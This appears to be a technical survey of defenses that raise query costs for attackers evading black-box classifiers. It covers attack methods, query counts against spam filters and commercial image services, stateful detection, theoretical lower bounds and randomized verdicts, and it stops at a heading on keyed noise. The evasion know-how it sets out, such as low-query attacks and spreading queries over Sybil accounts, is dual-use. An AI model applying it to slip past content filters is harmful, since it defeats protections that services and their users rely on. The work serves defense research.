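# Defending classifiers by raising the attacker's query costs: randomized answers, rate limits and stateful detection

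## What does an attacker gain from a query, and what does a query cost?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as spam and ordinary mail, or photographs of dogs and photographs of cats. In an evasion attack, an attacker alters an input so that the classifier misclassifies it but the input still does what the attacker wants. Many classifiers run on a company's servers, where outsiders cannot inspect them but can send inputs and read the answers. Attackers use those answers to find out which alterations work. One family of defenses makes this search slower, more expensive or riskier without moving the classifier's decision boundary, the dividing line between its classes.

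In *Classifier Evasion*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues give the example of a spammer whose message would be caught by a public webmail system's filter. The spammer opens a dummy account there, sends it variants of the message, and sees which ones get through. Each variant and the filter's verdict on it make up one query.

The spammer has reason to limit both changes to the message and queries. Each change takes the spam further from the text the spammer wanted to send, which lowers its value. Each query takes some resources, and a large number arouses suspicion. Spammers can spread their queries over several accounts, which security researchers call Sybil accounts, but this takes more work. An intruder testing an exploit against an intrusion detector faces similar constraints. The intruder can pad the exploit with instructions that do nothing, or swap one system call for an equivalent,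 but has to probe the detector to learn which disguise is enough. The worst-case number of queries for such a search is known mathematically for some simple families of classifier.

### What an answer reveals

An attacker with white-box access has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute the gradient offline. The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the input most quickly alters the classifier's scores. An attacker with black-box access can only query the model. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) divides the black-box setting by what a query returns. With score-based access, the answer includes numerical confidences, such as 0.83 for "dog" and 0.11 for "wolf". With hard-label access, which much of the literature calls decision-based, the answer is only the predicted class.

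Commercial services have differed in how much information they return. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) cites a Clarifai service that returned the probability that an image was unsafe for work, a Google Cloud Vision service that returned scores for only some of the top classes, and Google Photos, which showed labels without scores.

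For images, researchers measure the change to the input as a distance. An altered image x′ is an adversarial example if f(x′) ≠ y and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where x is the original image, y is its correct class, f(x′) is the class that the classifier assigns to x′, and ε is the largest change the attacker will accept. Two common distances are ℓ∞, the largest change to any single pixel value, and ℓ2, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A targeted attack, which must produce a particular wrong class, usually takes many more queries than an untargeted attack, which can produce any wrong class.

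Ilyas and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains from seeing scores as well as labels. They ran targeted attacks on a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with the same limit on how much an image could be changed. The median attack took 11,550 queries when the classifier returned scores for every class, 49,624 when it returned only the top class and its score, and 2.7 million when it returned only the label. The last increase, a factor of about 54, arose because the attack had to replace each missing score with a count of how often the target class came back for 50 randomly disturbed copies of an image. That factor is specific to this method, and later hard-label attacks make better use of labels.

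### How an attack spends its queries

*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) breaks query attacks down into three operations: estimating a direction, taking a step, and locating the boundary. Most attacks repeat some combination of these until they succeed or the query budget runs out.

To estimate a direction, the attacker sends many slightly disturbed copies of the current image and compares the answers. For score-based attacks, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, write the usual estimate in a form equivalent to

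ĝ = (1/n) · Σ [(s(x + μuᵢ) − s(x)) / μ] · uᵢ

where s is the classifier's margin (the score of the top class minus that of the runner-up), each of the n vectors uᵢ is a random direction, and μ is a small number. Each random direction enters the average weighted by how much the margin changed along it. The average therefore points roughly along the gradient, and a move the opposite way shrinks the margin. With labels alone, the attacker replaces the bracket with +1 where the disturbed image fools the classifier and −1 where it does not. This works only close to the decision boundary, because elsewhere nearly all the copies get the same label and the attacker learns next to nothing. In either version the copies must lie close together, since answers from far away say little about the slope at x.

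To take a step, the attacker moves the current image along the estimated direction, or a random one, and checks the result. Attackers usually take smaller steps as they approach a good adversarial example, so consecutive images differ less and less as the run goes on.

The attacker finds the boundary by bisection. They take the line between the original image and one that fools the classifier, query the midpoint, keep the half that still crosses the boundary, and repeat. Ten queries locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the line's length, and by then successive queries are almost identical.

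Four attacks recur in experiments on defenses. NES (natural evolution strategies), by Ilyas and colleagues, estimates a direction from pairs of copies of the image disturbed by opposite noise, then steps along it. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced Boundary Attack, which starts from an image that already fools the classifier, such as random noise. It walks at random along the boundary towards the original, keeping only the moves that still fool the classifier. HopSkipJump, by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, also works inwards from an image that fools the classifier, but it estimates a direction using the failed moves that Boundary Attack discards. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) introduced an attack of the same name, which recolors randomly placed squares of pixels and keeps each change that lowers the margin, without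 estimating a direction.

| Attack | Answer it needs | Estimates a direction | Takes steps | Locates the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Scores (a slower version uses labels) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Boundary Attack | Label | No | Yes | Yes, by small moves towards the original |
| HopSkipJump | Label | Yes | Yes | Yes, by bisection |
| Square Attack | Scores | No | Yes | No |

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) found in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that the ℓ2 version of HopSkipJump on ImageNet used 93% of its queries for single checks of nearby points and only 7% for searches along a line. A defense that spoils the direction estimate made from those checks therefore affects nearly all of this attack's queries. Square Attack makes no such estimate for the defense to spoil.

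An attacker can also use fewer queries by accepting a larger change to the image. In the experiments of Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, untargeted HopSkipJump on ImageNet reached a median ℓ2 distance from the original image of 9.75 after 1,000 queries, 2.30 after 5,000 and 0.84 after 20,000. For ImageNet images, these distances come to roughly 6, 1.5 and 0.5 brightness levels per pixel, out of 255. A defense that cuts the search short may therefore still leave the attacker with an adversarial example, but one that differs more from the original image.

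Attacks now need far fewer queries than they once did. Boundary Attack originally needed more than 100,000 to find small changes reliably, and according to Debenedetti and colleagues, its successors need one to three orders of magnitude fewer. When the attacker can see the classifier's scores, an attack can need very few queries. Square Attack averaged 197, 73 and 31 on three undefended ImageNet classifiers, for untargeted attacks under an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05. Targeted attacks with hard-label access are harder, but they also need fewer queries than before. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks of this kind at limits of 500 to 5,000 queries. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports gains over earlier hard-label attacks that are largest when few queries are allowed, in tests that included commercial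 services. A defense that would have been enough against an attack needing millions of queries may do little against one needing a few hundred.

### What a query costs

Most obviously, queries cost money and take time. Ilyas and colleagues gave the example in 2018 of Clarifai, which charged $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500. At that price, their median attack with full scores would cost about $22, and the label-only attack about $6,500. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright noted in 2019 that Google's image service accepted 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, the same two attacks would take about six minutes and 25 hours, respectively.

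Such sums treat all queries alike, which is realistic for a paid image-labeling service and much less so for a filter. Someone who uploads a forbidden image and gets caught has more to lose than someone who uploads a holiday photograph. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, a 2024 critique of research on evasion attacks, lists rate limits, block lists and human review among the consequences of a bad query. Debenedetti and colleagues express the attacker's total cost as

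cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

where Q_total counts all queries, c₀ is the base cost of each, Q_flagged counts the queries that the classifier assigns to the forbidden class, and c_flagged is the much larger extra cost of each of those. "Flagged" here refers to the classifier's own verdict on a single input, with no judgment about whether the sender is mounting an attack.

The second term can dominate, because an attacker who searches along the boundary often submits inputs that are still in the class they want to escape. In the ImageNet tests of Debenedetti and colleagues, such inputs made up at least half of the queries in every attack. At the same target distance, they accounted for 953 of 1,752 queries for HopSkipJump and 3,843 of 4,555 for Boundary Attack. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) gives the example of the social network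 X, which allows 2,400 posts a day per account but suspends an account after roughly 5 to 10 violations. If half of the attacker's posts break the rules and the limit is 10 violations, the account is suspended after about 20 posts.

The base cost still matters, however. Salmani and colleagues describe attacks that limit flagged queries by sending about a million unflagged ones for every hundred flagged. They estimate that the hundred flagged posts would use up 10 accounts, while the million unflagged ones would require about 400 accounts to stay under the daily limit.

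### Three ways to raise the cost

A service can put less information into each answer, most simply by withholding scores. Randomized defenses add randomness to the input, the model or the answer, an idea that Nelson and colleagues trace to Biggio, Fumera and Roli. Brendel and colleagues thought in 2017 that random elements inside a model would severely impede attacks that estimate gradients from scores. Javeri and colleagues are less hopeful about plain noise, because an attacker can average over it. If the noise is independent from one query to the next, n repetitions shrink the random error by a factor of √n, so halving the error takes four times as many queries. Javeri and colleagues instead propose a deterministic method that alters the scores slightly, keeping the top class but steering the attacker's direction estimate away from the true gradient.

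A service can also limit queries or make them more expensive through rate limits, fees, or checks such as requiring a phone number or credit card for each new account. These measures hinder every attack that needs queries, but they also burden every customer.

The defender can also watch for suspicious sequences of queries and act against them. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) observe that attack queries cluster far more tightly than ordinary ones. Their system stores each user's past queries and cancels the account when new ones come too close to the old, so they measure how many accounts an attack uses up. Other stateful detectors reject the query but leave the account open. Both kinds of detector respond when they judge a query too similar to a stored one, which Feng and colleagues call a collision.

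Adversarial training, the best-known defense against adversarial examples, retrains the classifier on altered inputs with their correct labels. This moves the decision boundary, with the aim that small changes no longer fool the classifier. Javeri and colleagues note that adversarial training is often resource-intensive and can lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. Raising query costs avoids the retraining but leaves every existing adversarial example in place. It therefore does little to stop an attacker who can find one with few queries, for instance by practicing on a surrogate model (the attacker's own imitation of the target). The two approaches can be combined to make adversarial examples harder to find and to force the attacker to make larger changes.

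Whether a query-cost defense is worth having depends on how much it raises the attacker's total cost and how much it harms ordinary users. The same multiplier adds far less to the cost of an attack that needs few queries than to the cost of one that needs millions. Suppose a defense makes every attack need ten times as many queries. Square Attack's average on the weakest of its three targets rises from 31 queries to 310, which cost less than a dollar at the 2018 Clarifai price, ignoring the free allowance. The label-only attack rises from 2.7 million queries to 27 million, which cost about $65,000 at the same price. Ordinary users may get less accurate answers or less useful confidences, wait longer, pay more, or lose an account because their honest queries happened to look alike.

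## How many queries does evading an undefended classifier take?

Research on this question began with spam filters, where each change to a message costs the spammer something. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, wrote that cost as

A(x) = Σ c_d · |x_d − x*_d|

where x* is the message the spammer would most like to send, x_d is the value of feature d (how often a given word appears, for instance), and c_d is the price of changing that feature by one unit. The product's name has a high price and a filler word a low one. The minimal adversarial cost, or MAC, is the lowest value of A(x) among all the inputs that the classifier allows.

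An attacker who could see the whole classifier could compute the MAC offline, but one who can only send queries has to approximate it. Near-optimal evasion means finding an allowed input whose cost is at most (1 + ε) times the MAC. Researchers call such an input an ε-approximate instance of minimal adversarial cost, or ε-IMAC. Here ε is a proportion, so ε = 0.01 means a cost within 1% of the MAC. It is different from the limit on pixel changes, which is also written ε.

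The attacker starts with two bounds on the MAC: the cost C_high of an input that the classifier allows, and a cost C_low below which it blocks everything. Each bisection step tests the cost √(C_low · C_high) and replaces one of the bounds with it. Along a single line, the number of steps that brings the bounds within a factor 1 + ε of each other is

L = ⌈log₂( log₂(C_high / C_low) / log₂(1 + ε) )⌉

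where the outer brackets mean rounding up. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, call a family of classifiers ε-IMAC searchable if some method finds an ε-IMAC for every classifier in the family, using a number of queries that is at most polynomial in L and in D, the number of features. A polynomial count can still be enormous. An exponential one, however, would put a classifier with a few hundred features entirely out of reach.

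The theory's assumptions favor the attacker, who knows the features, can query any combination of feature values, and starts with one blocked and one allowed input. A real spammer can only send actual emails, and may not know how to write one with the desired feature values. The theory also assumes that the classifier stays fixed during the search and always gives the same answer to the same query. Nelson and colleagues left open whether randomized answers would provably force attackers to make more queries.

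### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results, and blocks the input if the total exceeds a threshold. Lowd and Meek's attacker starts with a blocked message, changes one feature at a time until it is allowed, and notes which change flipped the verdict. The attacker then bisects on that feature to find a point almost on the boundary, steps back a known distance, and changes each of the other features in turn until the verdict flips again. This gives each feature's weight relative to the first. Under the cost function above, the attacker only needs to change one feature, the one with the most weight per unit of cost. The procedure takes about one line search per feature, or on the order of D·L queries.

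Many spam filters record only whether a word is present. For such yes-or-no features, Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so an attacker cannot in general expect to learn the classifier efficiently. But they found an efficient way to evade it at no more than twice the MAC, provided every change has the same cost. The attacker starts from an allowed message and keeps undoing changes, or replacing two changes with one, as long as the message still gets through.

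Lowd and Meek tried an optimized version of this method on two linear filters trained on 500,000 hand-labeled Hotmail messages. The simulated spammer could add or remove only words from a fixed list. With a list of 1,000 common English words, the median attack took about 25,000 queries against one filter and 10,000 against the other. With 23,000 words, the medians rose to 261,000 and 119,000. More than half of the disguised messages came within 17% of the minimal cost, and none exceeded it by more than 50%. These figures exclude the 16% and 28% of runs in which the attacker never found a first word that flipped the verdict. Lowd and Meek designed the method to be easy to analyze, and expected an attacker with knowledge of spam filtering to need significantly fewer queries.

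### When one class is convex

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A linear classifier splits the space into two convex halves. Nelson and colleagues extended the theory to classifiers for which only one of the two classes has to be convex. The blocked class is convex, for example, in a filter that blocks a message only when it fails every one of several linear tests. The allowed class is convex in many anomaly detectors, which enclose normal traffic in a sphere or similar shape and block everything outside it.

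Suppose first that the blocked class is convex. The inputs that cost at most C form a diamond-shaped region around x*, with 2D corners that each differ from x* in only one feature. If the classifier blocks every corner, then by convexity it blocks everything between them, so the MAC is at least C. If it allows any corner, the MAC is at most C. The attacker can therefore test whether a given cost is enough with at most 2D queries, and L rounds of bisection on the cost find a near-optimal input with at most 2·D·L queries in total.

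The attacker can save queries by checking all the directions less often. The attacker picks one direction, bisects along it for about √L steps, and then tries every other direction at the highest cost that the classifier still blocked. If the classifier blocks them all, this single round of checks confirms √L steps of progress. If it allows one, the attacker has found a lower-cost direction and can permanently drop the first. Since each direction can drop out only once, the total is on the order of L + √L·D queries.

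Nelson and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, every method needs at least as many queries as the larger of D and L, which is the same order as L + D. With fewer than D queries, all the blocked inputs the attacker has seen lie in a flat slice of the space. The classifier would have given the same answers whether the blocked class was a large body or a much thinner one built around that slice. But the smallest change needed to evade the classifier differs so much between the two cases that no single input is near-optimal for both.

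The search is harder when the allowed class is the convex one, because that class can extend through a face of the diamond without containing any corner. Nelson and colleagues adapted a randomized method by Bertsimas and Vempala. The attacker walks at random inside the allowed region, using queries to stay within it, until the visited points form an even sample. The attacker then cuts the region through the center of the sample and discards the side that leads away from x*, which with high probability removes at least a third of the volume. The search needs about D cuts, each cut needs about D sample points, and each sample point needs about D³ steps of the walk, so the total is about D⁵ queries, ignoring logarithmic factors.

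All of this holds for the weighted sum of changes that Lowd and Meek used as their cost. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, also considered other measures, including the ℓ2 distance common in work on images. The D⁵ method carries over. When the blocked class is convex, however, the worst case under ℓ2 becomes exponential, with at least

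[ (1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1) ]^((D − 2)/2)

queries. For 1,000 features and ε = 0.01, this is about 10⁸⁵¹. The figure is less reassuring for a defender than it looks. It describes the worst classifier in the family, and the family also contains the linear classifiers, whose weights the attacker can simply learn. It also applies only to an attacker who insists on coming within 1% of the minimum. One who accepts an ℓ2 change about 32 times the minimum (the square root of 1,000) can go back to checking the corners.

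### A worked example

For a filter with D = 1,000 features, initial bounds a factor of 1,000 apart, and ε = 0.01, log₂(1,000) is 9.97 and log₂(1.01) is 0.0144. Their ratio is about 694, whose base-2 logarithm is 9.4, which rounds up to L = 10. The query counts under the weighted-sum cost are as follows.

| Case | Order of growth | Constants ignored | Constants from the proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex blocked class, separate search in each direction | D·L | 10,000 | 20,000 |
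| Convex blocked class, improved search | L + √L·D | 3,200 | 16,000 |
| Convex blocked class, least that any method needs | L + D | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Convex allowed class | D⁵ | 10¹⁵ | Not worked out |

At this size, the improved search needs about a fifth fewer queries than the simple one. Ignoring constants makes it appear to need only a third as many. Both methods have to cover two directions per feature, and the improved one also uses extra queries because of rounding and failed checks.

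The number of features affects the query count far more than the precision does. Tightening ε from 1% to 0.1% raises L only from 10 to 13, and keeping ε at 1% but starting with bounds a factor of a million apart raises it only from 10 to 11. An attacker therefore gains little by accepting a less precise result, and making the initial bounds harder to find helps a defender little.

At 1,800 requests a minute, the 16,000 queries in one convex case take about nine minutes, and the 10¹⁵ in the other take about a million years. Anomaly detectors may still be unsafe, because D⁵ is only the number of queries used by the best method that Nelson and colleagues had. They proved no matching lower bound, and an attacker who will accept a cost some way above the MAC may need far fewer queries.

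### Evading a classifier without learning its boundary

An attacker can evade a classifier without reconstructing it, and needs much less information to do so. For a general convex class, learning the boundary can take a number of queries exponential in D. After any set of queries, many classifiers remain consistent with the answers. Reconstructing the real one requires querying until the remaining candidates agree almost everywhere, while evasion requires only one input that is near-optimal for all of them, however much they disagree elsewhere. The search over corners gives the attacker verdicts along 2D rays from x* but leaves the boundary between those rays largely unknown.

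A defender therefore cannot rely on a complicated boundary to make the search take many queries. Reconstructing the boundary does have one advantage for the attacker, because the result can be reused. A spammer who knows a filter's weights can disguise every later message without another query, whereas one who has only searched outward from a single message must start again with the next. For linear classifiers, reconstruction takes no more queries than evasion, up to constant factors, so the attacker may as well reconstruct.

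### What a score adds to a label

The counts so far assume that each answer is only a verdict. If a linear classifier instead returns its total, g(x) = w·x + b, each answer gives one linear equation in D + 1 unknowns, the D weights and the constant b. Nelson and colleagues point out that D + 1 queries are then enough to recover the whole classifier. For example, the attacker can query an input with every feature at zero, which returns b, and then set one feature at a time to 1, which returns b plus that feature's weight.

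With 1,000 features, this takes 1,001 queries, while line searches on labels take on the order of 10,000. Withholding the score thus multiplies the number of queries by about L. A label carries at most one bit, so the attacker has to recover each weight bit by bit through bisection, while a score reveals it with one query. This increase is smaller than the factor of 54 that Ilyas and colleagues measured on a neural network, and the attack remains practical.

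### A lower bound from unpredictable boundaries

Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, proved a guarantee for two-class classifiers that holds against every possible attacker. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the learning algorithm, the distribution of inputs and the correct labels, but not the training set or the algorithm's random choices. After q yes-or-no queries, the attacker must commit to a rule for altering every possible input, each by no more than a fixed ℓ2 distance. The attack succeeds if this rule causes at least half as many errors as an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier could cause.

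Let κ be the probability of failure that the attacker will tolerate. Let P be the chance that the best single rule, chosen without any queries, succeeds against a classifier trained on a random training set. Then

q ≥ log₂( (1 − κ) / P )

An attacker who gets q yes-or-no answers can see at most 2^q different sequences of answers, and so can end up with at most 2^q different rules. Each rule succeeds against at most a fraction P of the classifiers that training might have produced, so together the rules succeed against at most a fraction 2^q · P, which must be at least 1 − κ. P is small when training could have led to many different boundaries, which Głuch and Urbanke describe as a boundary with high entropy.

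The bound is logarithmic, so it guarantees few queries unless the boundary is extremely unpredictable. If the best single rule works against one classifier in a million, the attacker needs at least 20 queries. To guarantee 1,000 queries, P would have to be around 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Scores weaken the guarantee further, because the same counting argument divides the bound by b when each answer carries b bits instead of one.

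Głuch and Urbanke use a toy problem to show how much the number of queries depends on the learning algorithm. The two classes lie on two parallel line segments in a plane. A nearest-neighbor classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example. Its boundary wiggles according to where the examples happened to fall, so an attacker who knows one stretch learns almost nothing about a distant one. Causing a large enough share of the achievable errors therefore takes a number of queries proportional to the size of the training set. If a classifier separates the same data with a straight line, the attacker can find that line with two binary searches, one for each of two points on it, however large the training set was.

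Researchers have argued that evading a simple neural network whose boundary is an ellipsoid in d dimensions takes at least on the order of d queries. They proved this for a simplified model of the network's errors and conjecture that it holds for the real network. An ellipsoid has about d² parameters, so they expect about d² queries to be enough for an attack.

Accuracy also helps the defender, but only slightly. If classifiers trained on different training sets do not tend to err on the same inputs, an attacker needs on the order of k queries to evade one with an error rate of 2⁻ᵏ. If the error rate is one in a thousand, errors are spread evenly across inputs, and a fully informed attacker could fool the classifier on half of all inputs, the lower bound is only eight queries.

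These bounds apply to an attacker who must prepare for the whole distribution of inputs before attacking any of them, so they don't directly apply to someone who wants to get a single image misclassified and can keep querying until it works.

### Neural networks

The convex theorems do not cover deep neural networks, because in general neither class is convex. A network may classify all 2D corners of the diamond correctly and still misclassify some inputs between them. Nelson and colleagues note that if a class is in several pieces, one piece can be arbitrarily close to x* where a search along lines will miss it. Even a class in one piece can have many local minima of distance to x*. An attacker therefore cannot generally show that an adversarial example is nearly as close to x* as possible.

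This does not make networks harder to evade in practice. Someone attacking an image classifier rarely needs the smallest possible change, only one small enough that people won't notice it or that the attacker will accept. Attacks published in 2026 find such changes in very few queries. All the results below are for untargeted attacks on undefended networks, with a limit on how much any pixel value can change.

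| Attack | Answer it needs | Network and images | Attack success rate | Median queries | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | Scores | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 99.8% | 116 | 233 |
| Square Attack | Scores | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 67 | 147 |
| RIBA | Scores | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 50 | 107 |
| DPAttack | Label | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 100% | 39 | 180 |

The figures for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, come from *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026). The paper's own attack, RIBA, saves queries by doing more computation between them. It uses the answers received so far to train a very small network that predicts how well an alteration will work. After each query, it updates this predictor 40 times and the distribution from which it draws new alterations 120 times.

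DPAttack, by Liu and colleagues, needs only labels. It starts from a pattern based on the image's frequencies, which is more likely to fool the network than random noise, and then flips the sign of the change in whole groups of pixels together. An ImageNet image is usually 224 by 224 pixels, which gives about 150,000 values, so a single round of checking corners would take up to 300,000 queries. DPAttack's median is 39 queries, which is possible because the attacker does not need the full gradient. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work which found that getting the sign right for the 20 to 30% of values with the largest gradients is enough to fool classifiers on more than 70% of images.

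Withholding scores has become a weaker defense against untargeted attacks. On ResNet-50, under the same limit on pixel changes, DPAttack averaged 180 queries using only labels, while Square Attack averaged 73 using scores. The comparison is rough because the figures come from separate experiments, but the ratio of about 2.5 is far below the factor of 54 that Ilyas and colleagues found in 2018 with targeted attacks.

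Commercial services were no harder to evade. Liu and colleagues used DPAttack against image-labeling services from Imagga, Google, Tencent and Baidu under the same limit. It succeeded on 75 to 100% of the images, with a mean of about 20 queries for each service. A version of CLIP, a large model that matches images to text descriptions, was more resistant. The attack succeeded on 88.5% of images within 3,000 queries, and with a higher query limit, the last few images raised the mean above 1,000.

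### How tight a cap, or how large a multiplier?

Attacks on undefended classifiers need so few queries that a defense based on raising the number must raise it a lot. On the undefended ResNet-50, DPAttack fooled the network on 55% of images within 50 queries, 66% within 100, and 92% within 500. With one of its settings tuned in advance, it succeeded on 37% of images within 10 queries. Even if an attacker could open only one account, a cap of 100 queries would leave about two-thirds of the images open to attack, and a cap low enough to protect most of them would restrict many ordinary customers.

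A defense that multiplies the number of queries would need a factor of more than 25,000 to raise DPAttack's median to a million. For the spam filters that Lowd and Meek attacked, a tenfold increase would already mean 100,000 to 250,000 queries for a spammer who knows to try only common words. But that higher count depends on the attacker using a method that wasn't designed to save queries.

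## What do the bounds say about classifiers that answer at random?

The query counts so far do not cover classifiers that answer partly at random, which Biggio, Fumera and Roli proposed as a defense. A single query to such a classifier reveals little about how likely it is to block a message, so an attacker should need more queries. Nelson and colleagues found this plausible in 2010 but pointed out that nobody had proved it.

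They first needed a new definition of the attacker's goal, because a randomized classifier may allow an input on one occasion and block it on the next. They suggested a randomized version of the MAC:

RMAC = min over x of [ A(x) + λ · P(the classifier blocks x) ]

Here A(x) is the cost of the changes, as before, and λ is the penalty the attacker assigns to failure. (The published formula uses the probability of being allowed instead of the probability of being blocked, presumably by mistake, since that would penalize success.) If the classifier is deterministic and λ is at least the MAC, the RMAC equals the MAC. If λ is smaller, the attacker does best to send the original message and let the filter block it.

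Nelson and colleagues proposed studying two families of randomized classifier. One has a fuzzy boundary, meaning that the verdict is uncertain within a strip of fixed width around an ordinary boundary. In the other, the chance of a block follows a statistical model such as logistic regression, where it rises along an S-shaped curve. A simpler scheme is to flip some verdicts at random, regardless of how far the input is from the boundary.

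### Flipped verdicts

If a classifier flips each of its answers independently with probability p, ordinary bisection fails quickly, because one wrong answer makes the attacker discard the half of the line that contains the boundary. With p = 0.1, ten answers are all correct only 35% of the time.

The attacker can instead divide the line into short intervals and track the probability that the boundary lies in each one. Each time, the attacker queries the point with half the probability on either side, then multiplies the probabilities on the side the answer indicates by 2(1 − p) and those on the other side by 2p. With p = 0.1, these factors are 1.8 and 0.2. A wrong answer sets the search back, but later answers can correct it.

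*Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) compares this search to sending a message over a noisy line. The message is the position of the boundary, and each query is one use of a line that garbles a bit with probability p. Information theory limits such a line to 1 − H(p) bits per use, where

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

is the binary entropy. A long search therefore takes about 1/(1 − H(p)) times as many queries as it would without noise. As Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, recount, Burnashev and Zigangirov showed in 1974 how to find the right one of n intervals, with probability of error δ, using on average at most

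[ log₂ n + log₂(1/δ) + log₂((1 − p)/p) ] / (1 − H(p))

queries. Any method needs on average at least about (1 − δ) · log₂ n / (1 − H(p)), so the multiplier is a real obstacle that a cleverer attacker cannot remove.

The cruder alternative keeps ordinary bisection but repeats each query and takes the majority answer. The table compares the two methods for the earlier example, a search over 694 intervals that takes ten queries without noise. With either method, the attacker accepts a 1% chance of ending in the wrong interval.

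| Chance of a flip | Multiplier for long searches | Average queries, Burnashev and Zigangirov (at most) | Queries with majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 36 | 90 |
| 0.25 | 5.3 | 94 | 330 |
| 0.4 | 34 | 574 | 2,350 |

In a search this short, noise raises the attacker's query count by more than the multiplier suggests, because many of the queries go into becoming 99% sure of the result. Majority voting takes two and a half to four times as many queries as that, because it has to make every step reliable, including early ones that later answers could have corrected.

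Karp and Kleinberg studied a more general problem in 2007, in which the error rate can vary along the line. Majority voting needs more repetition as the number of intervals grows, and they proved that a search can avoid this. But Gretta and Price estimate that the better of Karp and Kleinberg's two methods beats simple repetition only once the number of intervals reaches a 1 followed by about 100 billion zeros. Gretta and Price's own method gains more in practice. In a test with a billion positions, simple repetition needed 2.3 times as many queries as their method.

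With many features, the attacker must search in many directions and get all of them right. The filter with 1,000 features and a convex blocked class requires 2,000 directions. At p = 0.1, the attacker needs about 57 queries per direction, or 114,000 in total, for a 99% chance of getting every direction right. Without noise, the total is 20,000. At 1,800 requests a minute, the noise lengthens the attack from eleven minutes to about an hour. The number of queries per direction grows only with the logarithm of the number of directions, so the total remains polynomial.

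The flips affect ordinary users too. At p = 0.1 the filter blocks a tenth of the legitimate mail it would otherwise have delivered, and at p = 0.4 it is not much better than a coin toss. At p = 0.1 it also lets through a tenth of the spam it would have blocked, so a spammer willing to send ten copies of an unaltered message doesn't need to search for the boundary.

### A fuzzy boundary

A defender can spare most users by randomizing only the verdicts on inputs near the boundary. Let s be an input's distance past the point where the classifier blocks half the time, measured towards the allowed side. Suppose the chance of a block is

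P(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(4s/w))

This is the S-shaped curve of logistic regression, scaled so that the chance falls from 88% to 12% over a distance w, the width of the fuzzy strip.

To locate the 50% point with precision t, the attacker has to distinguish it from a point at distance t, where the chance of a block differs by about t/w. If the attacker sends the same input n times, the share of blocks has a standard error of 1/(2√n) near the 50% point. For the attacker to be about 95% sure, two standard errors must be no more than t/w, which gives

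n ≈ (w/t)²

Without noise, bisection would narrow a strip of width w to a precision of t in log₂(w/t) queries. Noise raises the number of queries from 4 to about 100 for a precision of a tenth of the strip's width, from 7 to about 10,000 for a hundredth, and from 10 to about a million for a thousandth.

Choosing the queries more cleverly does not help much. Under this curve, an answer is most informative at the 50% point, and n answers at that point cannot reduce the standard error below w/(2√n). The early steps of the search add few queries to the total because they need far fewer repetitions. Gretta and Price mention a similar problem in toxicology, where researchers look for the dose that kills half of a population. Doses well above or below it are easy to tell apart, but close to it the numbers of deaths and survivals are nearly equal.

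The number of queries an attacker needs depends on the shape of the curve. If the chance of a block instead fell in a straight line from 1 to 0, an attacker who knew the width w of the slope could find its end and step back half a width to the 50% point. The classifier never blocks beyond the end, so a single block means the slope has not yet ended. Finding the end takes only on the order of w/t queries.

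The fuzzy boundary does make the search provably harder in the sense of the 2010 question. Each additional bisection step halves t, which quadruples the number of queries needed to locate the 50% point. The number of queries therefore grows exponentially rather than polynomially in L, the number of steps, even with one feature.

But the attacker rarely needs that precision. Under this curve, an input 0.55w past the 50% point gets through 90% of the time, and one 1.15w past it gets through 99% of the time. The attacker can find the rough location of the strip and then move outward until an input gets through, say, 20 times in a row. An input with an 80% chance of getting through would pass that test about once in a hundred attempts. The test takes 20 queries regardless of the strip's width.

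The RMAC leads to a similar conclusion. Suppose a block is as bad for the attacker as a change of size 10w. The best input then lies 0.91w past the 50% point, and the classifier blocks it 2.6% of the time. Missing that spot by a tenth of the strip's width raises the combined cost by only about 0.02w, because moving further out requires a larger change but reduces the expected cost of blocks by almost as much. About 100 queries are therefore enough for an attacker who knows the shape of the curve. Doubling the queries would lower the combined cost by only another 0.01w.

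The defender can make evasion harder mainly by widening the strip. If its width w is 2% of the MAC, the attacker can evade the classifier 99% of the time with changes about 2.3% larger than at the 50% point. Making w comparable to the MAC would force the attacker to make much larger changes, but it would also give random verdicts to many more ordinary inputs.

### Noise fixed by a secret key

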